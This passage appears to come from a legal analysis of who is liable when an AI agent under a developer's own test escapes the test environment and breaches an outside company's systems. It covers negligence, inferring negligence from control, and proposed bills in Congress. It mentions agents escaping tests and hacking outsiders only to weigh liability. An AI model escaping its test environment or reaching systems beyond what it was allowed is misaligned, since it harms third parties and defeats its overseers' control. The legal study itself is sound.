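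If a developer trains a model and also runs the test, it is responsible under both the maker argument and the access argument, because it built the model and controlled what the model could reach. It can't blame a customer's settings or a supplier's model. An outsider who sues for negligence needs to show only that the developer was careless somewhere, not whether better training or a closed network would have been the more reasonable precaution.

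An old rule of evidence may also help, because it lets US courts infer negligence when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm and such accidents don't normally happen without negligence. Several companies usually share control of an agent, which makes negligence hard to infer. Here the developer may control the model, the harness, the network and the logs. It could argue that even careful testers can't predict everything a new model will do, but that argument is weaker after the first published incident, because other developers then know that an agent can escape a test.

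Joint control doesn't remove every dispute. If a contractor built the test environment, the developer could argue that the contractor determined what the agent could reach. A breached company that had left a weak password on its server might also lose part of its compensation, even though it had no reason to expect an AI company's test to find it. Intent and purely financial loss also remain obstacles, because they depend on the developer's state of mind and the kind of harm, not on how many companies were involved.

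Two proposals in Congress would treat such a developer differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so an outsider would still have to argue about which limits were reasonable. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make the developer liable for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care with both the model and the test.
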